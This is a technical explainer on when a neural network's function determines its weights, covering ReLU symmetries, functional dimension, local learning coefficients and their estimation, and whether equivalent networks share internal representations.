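The first neuron switches at x = −a, but the second neuron is off there, so the output has no kink at that point and a can vary freely. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, study networks with two hidden layers and at least two inputs. They prove that, for almost all weights, the function determines the boundary of a first-layer neuron if some second-layer neuron is active anywhere on that boundary.

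Another exception is that the function may not reveal which layer produces which kink. The networks −ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1 have the same shape and compute the same function: −1 up to x = 0, then a climb to 0 at x = 1, and 0 from there on. In the first network, the first layer produces the kink at 0 and the second layer produces the kink at 1, while in the second network the layers are reversed. With a single input, kinks are isolated points that cannot bend, so their shape does not reveal which layer they came from. Grillo and Montúfar conjecture that some architectures with a layer only one neuron wide have no identifiable weights. They also give a two-input function whose kinks form three rays from one point, and show that any one of the rays could come from the first layer. The two-input example requires specially chosen weights.

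### Orientation reversal

ReLU satisfies the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Replacing a neuron by its mirror image, which is active on the other side of the same boundary, therefore leaves behind a linear term z. If the terms from several reversed neurons add up to a constant, the output bias can absorb it. Ramakrishnan gives an example with three neurons:

ReLU(x + y − 2) + ReLU(−x − 1) + ReLU(−y − 1) − 6

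= ReLU(−x − y + 2) + ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(y + 1) − 10.

For example, at x = 3, y = 1, the first line is 2 + 0 + 0 − 6 = −4 and the second is 0 + 4 + 2 − 10 = −4. Reversing the neurons raises their sum by 4, because (x + y − 2) + (−x − 1) + (−y − 1) = −4, and lowering the bias from −6 to −10 cancels the increase. Positive rescaling cannot reverse a neuron, so the two sets of weights are not equivalent in the standard sense. The network is not reducible either, because its function has three separate straight boundaries and each needs its own neuron.

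The example works only because the incoming weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) happen to sum to zero. The first condition of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues' theorem excludes such linear relations. Ramakrishnan proves that for networks with one hidden layer, this identity is the only source of equivalent weights beyond the standard symmetries, once duplicate, disconnected and constant neurons have been merged or removed. An arbitrarily small change to any weights can leave only the standard symmetries. His example also contradicts a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), because it meets the lemma's conditions but has equivalent weights that the lemma excludes.

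In deeper layers, orientation reversal does not need a coincidence. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(u − 1), where u is never negative, and a neighbour computes ReLU(2u + 3), which is always on. Then

ReLU(u − 1) + ReLU(2u + 3) = ReLU(1 − u) + ReLU(3u + 2).

The neighbour absorbs the leftover term u − 1 and is still always on. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe this mechanism for a layer with any number of neurons. It also works with slightly different weights, so such reversals occur throughout whole regions of parameter space.

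### Functional dimension and hidden symmetries

Orientation reversal moves the weights to a separate point, so weights can be unique among their neighbours without being unique overall. Researchers call weights locally identifiable if every nearby setting with the same function is a rescaling of them. Local identifiability is easier to establish than full identifiability. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that Pierre Stock and Rémi Gribonval found a necessary and sufficient condition for local identifiability on a well-chosen finite set of inputs. No comparable result exists for full identifiability of deep ReLU networks.

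A related quantity, the functional dimension, counts the independent ways to change the function by changing the weights slightly. For a finite set of inputs, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to every weight form a matrix, and the functional dimension is the largest rank this matrix can have for any choice of inputs. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) interprets it as the local dimension of the set of functions the architecture can compute.

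The two-neuron network has six weights but a functional dimension of 4, because small changes to the weights can only move its two kinks and alter the two changes in slope. Rescaling accounts for the other two dimensions. For the duplicate neurons above, the functional dimension is 2. Both neurons have their kink at the same place, so to first order a small change in either one has the same kinds of effect on the function. Functional dimension can therefore vary with the weights, even within one architecture. When it is less than the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons, rescaling alone cannot account for the lost dimensions, and the weights have hidden symmetries.

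Grillo and Montúfar show that almost every ReLU architecture has weights without hidden symmetries. If the input and every hidden layer have a width of at least 2, there is an open set of identifiable weights, so any small enough change to weights in this set leaves them identifiable. The maximum functional dimension then equals the number of weights minus the number of hidden neurons. For ten inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons and one output, this is 231 − 20 = 211. Earlier results of this kind required layer widths that never increase, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input.

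The same architectures can also have open sets of weights that are not identifiable, even when the network is not reducible. Suppose two neurons in the second hidden layer compute p = u + 2v + 1 and q = 3u + v + 1, where u and v are never negative, and the network has two outputs, one receiving p and the other q. Both neurons are always on, so ReLU has no effect on them. We can replace p with p + tq and subtract tq when computing the first output. This preserves the function for every t above −⅓, because the new neuron also stays on. The value and output matrices of an attention head have the same freedom. Grillo and Montúfar prove that if the layer has at least two other neurons that switch between on and off, such a network can have two dimensions of freedom beyond rescaling, even though no smaller version of it computes the same function. A continuous family of equivalent weights therefore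 doesn't prove that a ReLU network has unnecessary neurons.

Other hidden symmetries appear only when layers are combined. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network is not, so checking a network piece by piece can miss some of its symmetries. For a class of networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck, they describe all equivalent weights for almost every choice of weights. The description depends only on the signs of the weights and leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two sets of weights compute the same function.

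An experiment in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* examined how common hidden symmetries are by drawing 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and estimating their functional dimension. The share with full functional dimension rose when input dimension and layer width increased together, and fell as the networks became deeper. The effect of depth is plausible, since each additional layer is another place where a kink can disappear. But these networks were randomly initialised, and training could remove hidden symmetries or create new ones.

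### From the theorems to trained networks

Where the theorems apply, the function determines the weights except for reordering and rescaling. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues consider this useful for interpretability, because an account of what a layer represents means more if no substantially different weights could have produced the same function. Beyond rescaling, large continuous families of exactly equivalent weights exist only if the network has superfluous neurons, neurons that act linearly on everything they receive, or kinks that later layers hide. Otherwise, the weights can vary this freely only if we compare the functions on limited data or accept approximate equality.

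Approximate equality makes a big difference, because two functions can be very close while their weights are far apart. Consider

100·ReLU(x) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.0001) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.0002).

The function is zero except for a narrow spike of height 0.01, so it is always within 0.01 of the zero function, which a network with all its weights at zero computes exactly. But the middle neuron of the spike must change the slope by 200, so however we rescale it, one of its weights must have absolute value greater than 14. A lower, steeper spike is closer to the zero function but needs weights even further from zero. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that sequences of networks like this exist for every architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer and every activation function in practical use. Being able to identify the weights from the exact function therefore doesn't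 guarantee, in general, that nearly equal functions have nearly equal weights.

Nobody seems to have measured how often trained networks meet the theorems' conditions, but some networks clearly do not. The feedforward layers of transformers usually have more neurons than the residual stream has coordinates, which violates the first condition of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, and most use smoother activation functions than ReLU. Grillo and Montúfar's results allow layers to widen, but show only that identifiable weights exist. Grillo and Montúfar list how much of parameter space such weights occupy as an open problem, and whether training tends to reach them is a further question. A network that violates the conditions could still have unique weights, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. There is also some practical evidence that functions can reveal weights. Rolnick and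 Kording's procedure approximately recovers the weights of deep ReLU networks, up to reordering and rescaling, when it can query the function on any input.

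## How much can a trained network's weights vary without changing its behaviour?

The uniqueness theorems concern networks whose outputs are exactly equal. If we also tolerate small changes in a network's outputs, its weights can usually vary much more. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures this freedom as a volume. V(ε) is the volume of the region of parameter space near the trained weights where the loss is at most ε higher than at those weights. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks more slowly the more degenerate the weights are.

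### Volumes and exponents

Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴ instead, the interval runs from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). Reducing ε from 1 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval's length from 2 to 0.02, but the second's only from 2 to 0.2.

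The exponents, ½ and ¼, are the local learning coefficients (LLCs) in these two cases. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) introduced the LLC, written λ, as a measure of a network's complexity. A lower LLC means more degeneracy, and a weight that never affects the loss has an LLC of 0. The exponent is more useful than the volume because the volume depends on the units. With a loss of 100w², the interval is ten times shorter than with w² at every ε, but it still shrinks as ε^(1/2). For the same reason, rescaling a neuron does not change the LLC.

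When the loss is a sum of N squares, one for each weight, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(N/2), so each weight adds ½ to the LLC. Further weights that have no effect on the loss add nothing, so doubling the LLC gives the number of weights that matter. Doubling the LLC also counts the combinations of weights that matter. The two duplicate neurons described earlier together compute 3·ReLU(x) whenever their outgoing weights u and v add up to 3. Their loss is proportional to (u + v − 3)², so the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the LLC is ½ even though there are two weights.

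Now take a network that computes w₁w₂x and should always output zero. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best weights form a cross. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region with w₁²w₂² ≤ ε has the area

V(ε) = 4 ∫₀¹ min(1, √ε/w₁) dw₁ = 4√ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)).

The LLC at the centre of the cross is again ½, but the logarithm makes the area shrink a little more slowly than √ε. In general, V(ε) behaves like c·ε^λ·(ln(1/ε))^(m−1) for small ε, where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The multiplicity is 2 for the cross and 1 for the earlier examples.

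A simpler way to look for free directions is to use the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves at a point. For a sum of squares, half the Hessian's rank equals the LLC. For w⁴, the second derivative at zero is zero, so the weight looks completely free, even though moving it far enough raises the loss. The whole Hessian is also zero at the centre of the cross, where either weight can move freely by itself but moving both raises the loss. Half the Hessian's rank is therefore only a lower bound on the LLC.

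| Loss | Low-loss region | LLC at the minimum | Half the Hessian's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | Interval of length 2ε^(1/2) | ½ | ½ |
| w⁴ | Interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ | 0 |
| (u + v − 3)² | Straight strip | ½ | ½ |
| w₁²w₂², at the centre | Thickened cross | ½ | 0 |
| (y + x²)², at the origin | Curved strip | ½ | ½ |

Measuring weights one at a time can also mislead, as the last row shows. With x fixed at zero, the loss is y² and the LLC is ½. With y fixed at zero, the loss is x⁴ and the LLC is ¼. These add up to ¾, but the LLC of the full loss is ½, because y can cancel the effect of x along the curve y = −x².

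Watanabe's theory explains why degeneracy matters for an idealised Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with each example. After n examples, it favours regions where n·L + λ·ln n is small, where L is the loss and λ is the LLC. Suppose one solution's loss is 0.01 higher than another's but its LLC is 10 lower. The learner favours this more degenerate solution until it has seen about 9,100 examples, and then favours the one with lower loss. Researchers have observed similar trade-offs in training by gradient descent, but the theory does not yet explain them because gradient descent is not Bayesian updating.

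### Comparing outputs at a finite tolerance

The usual LLC is based on the training loss, which creates two problems for interpretability. Networks with equal training loss can compute different functions, and the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, which training often stops before reaching. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the behavioural loss, which compares a network's outputs with those of the original network. The original weights have zero behavioural loss, so they are always at a minimum. Because requiring zero behavioural loss is stricter than requiring equal training loss, the LLC can only stay the same or rise when the behavioural loss is used.

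They also keep ε finite. The standard definition takes the limit as ε goes to zero, which corresponds to infinite data and detects only exact degeneracy. Their version is the exponent at a chosen tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε ln V(ε),

the slope of ln V against ln ε. Twice this value, computed from the behavioural loss, is what they call the effective parameter count. They conjecture that it is the number of parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour up to that tolerance.

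Their example shows how the count can depend on the tolerance. Let the loss be c²w² + w⁴, where c is a small number. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴, so the behaviour changes when ε is of the order of c⁴. (Bushnaq and colleagues print the threshold as c^(1/4), which does not follow from this loss.) When ε is much larger than c⁴, the fourth-power term dominates, V(ε) is about 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) is about ¼. When ε is much smaller, the quadratic term dominates, V(ε) is about 2√ε/c, and λ(ε) is about ½. In between, if w is the end of the low-loss interval, the exponent is (c² + w²)/(2c² + 4w²). For c = 0.1 this gives:

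| Tolerance ε | Length of the interval | λ(ε) | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.995 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.0002 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The same weight counts as half a parameter or a whole one depending on how much change in behaviour we tolerate, so the number of effective parameters in a trained network is ambiguous unless we state that tolerance.

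*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) also works at a finite tolerance, but estimates the local volume itself instead of the exponent. It defines closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the method can also be used far from a minimum of the training loss.

### Freedom that depends on the data

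Bushnaq and colleagues identify three features of a network's activity that allow its weights to vary without changing its output on a given dataset. They start with the weight from activation j in one layer to neuron i in the next. A small change to this weight affects the output in proportion to the activation multiplied by the neuron's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that neuron's input. If the activations or the gradients are linearly dependent, the effects of some combinations of small weight changes therefore cancel.

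Consider a layer of four neurons that receive three activations, h₁, h₂ and h₃, and feed two outputs. It has 12 incoming and 8 outgoing weights, not counting biases.

Suppose first that h₃ = h₁ + h₂ on every input in the dataset, so the activations occupy only a plane in their three-dimensional space. If we add t to a neuron's weights from h₁ and h₂ and subtract t from its weight from h₃, its input changes by t(h₁ + h₂ − h₃), which is zero. Each of the four neurons can have its own t, so this one relation gives four free directions, along which the weights can move any distance.

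Gradients can be related in the same way. Suppose a small change in the input of neuron 1 always has the same effect on the outputs as an equal change in the input of neuron 2. If we increase the weight from h₁ to neuron 1 by t and reduce the weight from h₁ to neuron 2 by t, the effects cancel to first order. The same is true for the weights from h₂ and h₃, which gives three such directions. But the cancellation may fail for larger changes. If the two neurons are identical and use the smooth GELU function, raising one input and lowering the other leaves an error proportional to t². The loss then grows as t⁴, so the direction looks free in the Hessian but is only very flat.

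The third source is synchronised neurons, which are ReLU neurons that switch on and off together across the data. Suppose two neurons have preactivations p and q that are both positive on some of the data and both negative on the rest. For any positive t, ReLU(q + tp) then equals ReLU(q) + t·ReLU(p) on the data, so we can add tp to q and adjust the outgoing weights to keep the output the same. For example, if p = 2 and q = 5, with outgoing weights 3 and 1, the neurons contribute 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11 to the output. If we add p to q and reduce the first outgoing weight to 2, they still contribute 2 × 2 + 1 × 7 = 11.

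If the inputs to k synchronised neurons are linearly independent on the data, the block has k² free directions, k of which are the ordinary rescalings. Four neurons fed by three activations cannot meet this condition. If all four are synchronised, the example layer multiplies the activations by a single 2 × 3 matrix whenever the neurons are on. The matrix's six entries determine what the layer does on the data, which leaves 20 − 6 = 14 free directions. Always-on neurons, discussed earlier with hidden symmetries, are a special case of synchronised neurons, and so is a layer with no nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that attention heads with the same attention pattern on all the data behave similarly. Two such heads of size 128 can mix their values, which adds 2 × 128² = 32,768 dimensions to the freedom each already has.

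| What holds on the data | Free directions in the example layer |
|---|---|
| One linear relation among the three activations | 4, one per neuron |
| One linear relation among the four neurons' gradients | 3, one per incoming activation, not always free beyond second order |
| The neurons form two synchronised pairs | 8, including 4 ordinary rescalings |
| All four neurons are synchronised | 14, including 4 ordinary rescalings |

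The counts can overlap, so we cannot always add them, but we can if h₃ = h₁ + h₂ and the neurons form two synchronised pairs, with no further coincidences. The activations then give 4 free directions and the pairs give 8, which leaves 20 − 12 = 8 effective parameters. A direct count gives the same number. Whenever a pair is on, it multiplies two independent inputs by a 2 × 2 matrix to produce its contribution to the two outputs. The two pairs' matrices have eight entries in total, which determine everything the layer does on the data.

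Exact relations like these are unlikely in a real network, but approximate ones also count at a finite tolerance. If the typical activation along some direction is 0.01, changing the corresponding weight by 1 alters the next layer's inputs by only about 0.01, which adds a behavioural loss of the order of 0.0001. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat directions in which the activations vary by less than about √ε as absent. They do not expect the three sources to account for all the degeneracy in real networks. They propose a new set of coordinates, called the interaction basis, to remove the freedom that comes from activations and gradients.

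These changes to the weights can have visible effects when the network receives new inputs. If a new input gives the activations (1, 1, 3), the sum h₁ + h₂ no longer equals h₃, so the first change shifts a neuron's input by −t. The synchronised neurons can also stop being synchronised. With p = 2 and q = −1, the original weights contribute 6 and the altered ones 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues partly answer this by noting that weight decay, the penalty on large weights, tends to remove whatever part of the weights makes no difference on the training data. In the example, it would push each neuron's weights towards values that make the neuron insensitive to any departure from h₃ = h₁ + h₂. Training may therefore select one of many sets of weights that are equivalent on the training data. But this selection comes from the penalty, and the data alone would allow networks that respond very differently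 to the new input.

### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at the trained weights),

where nβ sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. To see why this works, suppose the probability of drawing w is proportional to exp(−nβ·L(w)). If L = w², the average loss is 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½. If L = w⁴, the same calculation gives ¼. A weight that never affects the loss adds nothing.

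Researchers usually draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that reduces the loss, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise. The setting γ controls the strength of the pull. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) explains that the samples should cover the volume around the minimum without reaching other minima nearby. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes a similar compromise for the sampling temperature. A large nβ keeps the samples close to the starting point and reduces bias, but it also slows exploration and makes the estimates noisier. If nβ is too small, the samples can move into a different basin.

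Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested several samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear function in between. These are among the few networks whose exact LLC is known. For networks of up to about 100 million weights, every sampler seemed able to estimate the LLC correctly on average at some step size, but many plain SGLD runs failed at those step sizes. Versions that adapt the step to each weight were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, but they overestimated the LLC at less degenerate points. In a small transformer, where the true LLC is unknown, plain SGLD could give plausible but wrong estimates with no warning sign. Even the accurate results lack a theoretical explanation, because existing proofs that such samplers converge rely on conditions that deep linear networks violate.

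In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs throughout the training of language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, from the open Pythia family of transformers. The estimates were in the hundreds. If each weight of the largest model mattered independently, its LLC would be about 3.45 billion. The researchers call values like these estimates unrealistic, so the estimates don't show that almost all the weights are free. Sampling was unstable at the one temperature that the theory recommends, and other temperatures gave different estimates. The researchers therefore compare LLCs only within one model, using the same settings throughout its training.

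Used in this way, the estimates track how hard a model is to compress. The researchers rounded each model's weights to a limited number of values and found the smallest number that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of training checkpoints, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC (R² = 0.98). Some of this agreement may arise only because both quantities rise during training. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, reports that LLCs can distinguish models trained under different settings even when their training losses are similar.

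### Circuits and geometry in a billion-parameter model

If a network's performance on a task depends heavily on one part, we might expect the task to constrain that part's weights more tightly than the rest. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) tested this in Pythia-1B. It tracked 144 components, one for each attention head (128) and feedforward layer (16), across the model's 154 saved training checkpoints.

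The task was to close nested brackets of four types, as in ( [ ] { } ). An algorithm can solve it by keeping a list of open brackets, called a stack, and closing the most recent one. The researchers chose this task because the correct values of all the intermediate variables are known. By the end of training, Pythia-1B's top prediction was the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the tested positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

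Ji and colleagues first identified a circuit by intervening on the network's activity, without using any measure of geometry. Its 26 components together encode the brackets, update the stack, read off the type of bracket required and produce the answer. To check this account, they removed the stack-carrying directions from the components that write the stack. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. When they removed the same number of random directions instead, accuracy stayed between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

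They then varied the weights of one component at a time and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions. This is a behavioural loss that uses KL divergence instead of squared difference. They accepted only changes that kept the divergence below 0.02 and accuracy within two percentage points, and that met some further limits. Within these limits, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. When they changed the weights by about 2.5 per cent of their typical size, the Hessian predicted the average loss to within 0.04 per cent.

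When the loss is quadratic, we can calculate the LLC estimate from the Hessian without sampling. A direction with curvature μ contributes ½ · k/(1 + k), where k is μ multiplied by a sensitivity setting that acts like 1/ε. A direction with k = 99 contributes 0.495, almost the full ½, and one with k = 0.01 contributes only 0.005. The total is therefore a soft count of the constrained directions.

Raising the sensitivity tenfold typically multiplied this count by about four, and by more at the highest settings. If a component's directions divided clearly into constrained and free ones, the count would have levelled off. Instead, the curvatures form a continuous range with no gap, so no natural boundary separates the weights that matter from those that do not. In this real language model, as in the one-weight example, the effective parameter count depends on the tolerance.

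#### Does the geometry match the circuit?

At the final checkpoint, removing a component's output tended to have a larger effect when the component's LLC estimate was higher. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.64 across all components, 0.51 among attention heads and 0.80 among feedforward layers. At the sensitivity the researchers used for this comparison, ranking components by LLC estimate gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by the Hessian's trace (a correlation of 0.997). The trace is the sum of all the curvatures, so the result reflects how steeply the loss rises overall more than how many directions are constrained.

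Across training, changes in a component's trace also correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51 after controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. Pairing each component's trace with the median effect of removal across all components gave a correlation of 0.50. The trace therefore gives little information about when a particular component takes on its role.

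At high sensitivity, the soft count was more specific. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own effect and only 0.13 with the median effect. But for the 26 circuit components, the correlation with their own effect was 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can grow stronger along directions that are already constrained. Suppose a component contributes s·θ to the output, with θ = 1 after training, and the loss is ½s²(θ − 1)². Removing the component by setting θ to zero raises the loss by ½s², so doubling s quadruples the increase, while the LLC is ½ for any positive s.

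Another measure is how sensitive the predictions are to a slight scaling of a component's output. Changes in this sensitivity had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the output. This is less surprising, since removing an output is an extreme case of scaling it down.

Redundancy creates a further difference between geometry and causal effect. Suppose a network computes a + b − ab, with a = b = 1. Setting either weight to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0, so either weight is enough on its own. With u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error is u²v², which is zero on the same cross as before. Each weight therefore appears completely free when we test it alone. The eight attention heads in Pythia-1B's first layer showed some of this pattern. Removing all eight did far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, while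 their joint LLC estimate was 5.8 per cent below the sum of the individual estimates.

#### What the standard sampler measured

Ji and colleagues also ran ordinary SGLD on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints each. With standard settings, none of the runs ended in the region where predictions stay nearly the same. The weights typically moved a distance of three to seven times their usual size from where they began. The LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, which is impossible for a true LLC. The starting weights were not at a minimum of the loss being sampled, so the sampler could lower the loss by, in effect, training the model further on the test strings. When the pull toward the starting weights was strong enough to keep the samples nearby, it overwhelmed the loss, and the samples reflected little except the pull.

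This casts doubt on SGLD estimates for large models unless researchers check how far the samples have moved. It does not directly overturn the compression results, because Urdshals and colleagues used an adaptive sampler, a different loss and different settings. An inaccurate LLC estimate can also still correlate with compressibility or with stages of training.

The agreement between geometry and circuit comes from only one model and one artificial task. On brackets in ordinary text, where the researchers had not identified a circuit and had only 177 positions to test, the correlation at the final checkpoint was 0.16, compared with 0.64 on the artificial task. The correlation also depended on how they scaled the changes to the weights. Their main measurements scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they used changes of the same absolute size for all weights,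 the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial task and 0.56 on ordinary text. Unlike the true LLC, these finite-scale estimates depend on the units of the weights, so a rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged can alter them.

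## Do networks with the same function work in the same way inside?

Some changes to the weights clearly preserve the mechanism. In the two-neuron network, swapping A and B only renames the neurons, and rescaling A only changes the units of its activity.

Other changes preserve the function but alter how the network computes it. The networks −ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1 from earlier both clip their input to the range from 0 to 1 and then subtract 1. The first network clips from below before it clips from above, and the second does the reverse. For inputs of −3 and −5, the first hidden neuron outputs 0 both times in the first network, but 4 and 6 in the second. Renaming or rescaling neurons cannot turn 0 and 0 into 4 and 6, and neither can any other function of the first network's value, because that value is the same for both inputs.

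We could say that two networks with the same function share a mechanism if we can translate the internal states of one into those of the other, so that every intervention on one has a counterpart on the other with the same effect.

### A change of basis

It is harder to say whether two networks work in the same way inside when a layer has no nonlinear function. For example, let a network compute W₂W₁x, and let A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], which adds the second coordinate to the first. Replacing W₁ by AW₁ and W₂ by W₂A⁻¹ doesn't change the function, because (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁) = W₂W₁.

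Suppose W₁ and W₂ are both the identity matrix, so the network copies its two inputs. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular. After the change, they produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The new outgoing matrix subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so the outputs stay the same.

On one reading, this is a different representation. The first hidden neuron used to respond only to the input (1, 0) but now responds to both inputs. Setting it to zero used to have no effect on the output for (0, 1) but now changes that output to (−1, 1). An analyst who measures cosines would conclude that the network represents the two inputs as related.

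On the other reading, the new network has the same representation in different coordinates. Setting the first neuron to zero in the old network corresponds exactly to overwriting the first neuron's value with the second's in the new one. Both interventions give (0, 0) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the input (0, 1). Every other intervention on the hidden layer also has an exact counterpart, so by the standard above the mechanism is unchanged.

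The better reading depends on whether individual neurons have a special status. ReLU gives them one, because it acts on each neuron separately and A does not pass through it. In a linear layer, the function gives no reason to prefer one set of coordinates over another, but the choice can still affect other properties, such as how the network responds to errors in its weights.

### Equivalent solutions in linear networks

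Two-layer linear networks are simple enough to analyse completely. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the weights that minimise such a network's training error, provided the hidden layer is not a bottleneck. They distinguished four classes of solution by what else the weights minimise. For each class, they asked whether the task determines the similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden vectors for every pair of inputs.

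| Class of solution | What the weights minimise besides training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | The size of the hidden activity and of W₂ | Unique |
| Minimum weight norm | The size of W₁ and W₂ | Unique |

General solutions have to agree only on the training inputs. Least-squares solutions all compute the same function on every input, but their hidden representations can still differ. To show how much, Braun and colleagues trained networks to link items to their positions in a hierarchy, then chose equivalent weights that arranged the items' hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. Under either minimum-norm rule, the similarities between hidden vectors follow the hierarchy instead, although the weights can still rotate or reflect the vectors.

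The copying network shows why. Its squared weights add up to 4 before the change of basis and to 6 after it. The smallest sum any equivalent weights can have is 4, and only rotations and reflections of the original hidden layer achieve it. These all keep the two hidden vectors perpendicular.

Networks with the same function can differ by more than a choice of coordinates. A network that has to output x₁ and ignore x₂ can still carry x₂ in a hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of zero, whereas minimum-norm solutions drop x₂. No translation can recover x₂ from a hidden layer that lacks it, so the two kinds of network represent different information, even though the part that produces the output may be the same.

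When a fixed decoder stops working on a network's hidden activity, this is weak evidence that the network has changed what it computes. Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift at random among equivalent solutions and found that a linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activity soon failed. In the copying network, a decoder that detects the input (1, 0) from the first neuron would fail after the change of basis, but a retrained decoder would work perfectly.

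They also tried to predict one network's hidden activity from another's by linear regression. Success depended mainly on the class of solution and much less on whether the networks computed the same function. Least-squares solutions, which carry surplus information, predicted the activity of other networks well even when the functions differed. Comparisons of similarity matrices were reliable only within a class that has a unique matrix. For the other classes, the correlations changed unpredictably as the weights drifted. Even two networks with the same function matched imperfectly if one had minimum representation norm and the other minimum weight norm.

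Noise helps explain why training might favour some of these solutions. Random errors in the input affect the output only through the product W₂W₁, so they do not favour one representation of a function over another, but errors in the weights do. If we add small random errors of equal size to all the weights of the copying network, the expected squared error is 50 per cent higher after the change of basis than before. Braun and colleagues prove that, with suitably scaled noise, the solutions most robust to errors in the weights are exactly those with minimum representation norm. Good performance on new data, however, does not require a unique representation.

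They found similar behaviour in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. After training from small initial weights, the similarity matrix reflected the digit classes. They then altered one network until its hidden activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted digit stayed the same for every training image. This alteration changed the network's exact outputs, but changes that preserved the function exactly could also remove the task's structure from the similarity matrix. Most networks altered without changing their function became more sensitive to errors in their weights. Networks with duplicated neurons were less affected because the errors partly averaged out.

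### Features that persist in nonlinear networks

Theiss and colleagues explain how equivalent ReLU networks can have almost uncorrelated similarity matrices. They studied networks with one hidden layer and treated each neuron's activity across the inputs as a feature. They prove that the known parameter symmetries can only add, duplicate or rescale features, or reverse these changes.

In their XOR example, gradient descent found six different two-neuron solutions, which fall into two families. Networks from different families agree on the four XOR inputs but compute different functions on other inputs, and their similarity matrices are almost uncorrelated. The researchers took a network from one family, added a neuron from the other with an outgoing weight of zero, duplicated that neuron and scaled up both copies. This left the network's function unchanged but made its similarity matrix resemble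 that of the other family.

The same trick works on the two-neuron network described at the start. Suppose we add a neuron C that computes ReLU(1000x) and has an outgoing weight of zero. For positive inputs, C's activity is much larger than that of A and B, so it dominates any comparison of hidden vectors. Ablating C would immediately show that it has no effect on the output.

Theiss and colleagues accordingly split the similarity matrix into an essential part, from features the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from features like C's. The symmetries can rearrange a ReLU network, but at least one neuron must still switch on or off at each boundary the function needs. A tanh network must contain every feature of the smallest equivalent network, up to scaling. The features the function needs are therefore much more stable than the overall geometry of the hidden activity.

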